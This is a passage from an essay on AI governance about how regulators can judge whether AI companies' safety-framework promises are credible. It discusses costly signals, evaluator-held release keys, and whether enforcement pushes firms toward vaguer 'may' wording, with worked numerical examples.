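Regulators sometimes make promises less informative by making them too easy to make. Toffel and Short mention an American waste-reduction programme that its government sponsor advertised as "free, voluntary, flexible". A firm could join by filling in a brief online form and then spend nothing, so any firm could afford to look environmentally responsible. Toffel and Short argue that officials who concentrate on attracting participants often destroy a programme's value as a signal.

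*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an essay by Miles Brundage whose title calls it an urgent priority to find credible ways to signal that AI development is benign. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to overpower them. It discusses costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that make the feared action difficult or impossible later.

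The second idea would suit the firm with the delayed launch. It could store its model so that nobody can release it without a key held by an outside evaluator, who hands over the key only if the model passes the evaluation. The regulator would then need to know much less about the firm's intentions. She would still have to check that the firm had no second copy of the model and that the evaluator didn't depend on the firm for income.

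### Will enforcement make promises vaguer?

One objection to enforcing frameworks is that firms will avoid fines by writing "may" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. They did not test whether fear of enforcement was the reason, and companies wrote much of this language before California could fine them for departing from their frameworks.

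It can even help the regulator when firms switch to vaguer words. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms are reliable, meaning they would delay after a failed test, and 60 are not. With no penalty, all 100 write "will", and she learns nothing. A fine leads 48 of the unreliable firms and 4 of the reliable ones to write "may" instead. Of the 48 firms that still write "will", 36 would delay, so credibility is 75% and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. She can start her inspections with the other 52.

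The objection is much stronger if reliable firms also switch to "may". They might do so because their tests are noisy and they fear a fine for an honest mistake. If only 4 reliable and 2 unreliable firms still write "will", the ratio is a respectable 3, but the regulator has learned almost nothing about the 94 firms that now write "may". She should therefore report both how informative a promise is and how many firms make one.

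Lawmakers can limit the retreat by requiring each clause to name the test, the pass mark, the action that follows a failure, the deadline and anyone who can grant an exception. A clause that said only "We may consider delaying" would not meet this requirement. Firms could still pick a lenient pass mark, but readers could compare it with other firms' marks and might learn something about the firm, even though every firm had to publish one. Europe's code of practice already does some of this by requiring signatories' frameworks to meet specified criteria. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the firm had met it, and that commitments be tailored to different kinds of company.

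The rules have to require the right things. Responsible Care had more than 100 practices but no target for emissions, so a firm could follow many of them and still pollute heavily. Today's AI frameworks have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable quantities.

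Fixed pass marks also carry a risk in a young field, because they may turn out to be badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical for this reason. A regulator could let a firm change a pass mark as long as the firm publishes the new one, with its reasons, before running the test. The firm could then correct a bad number, but it couldn't lower the mark after seeing its product fail.
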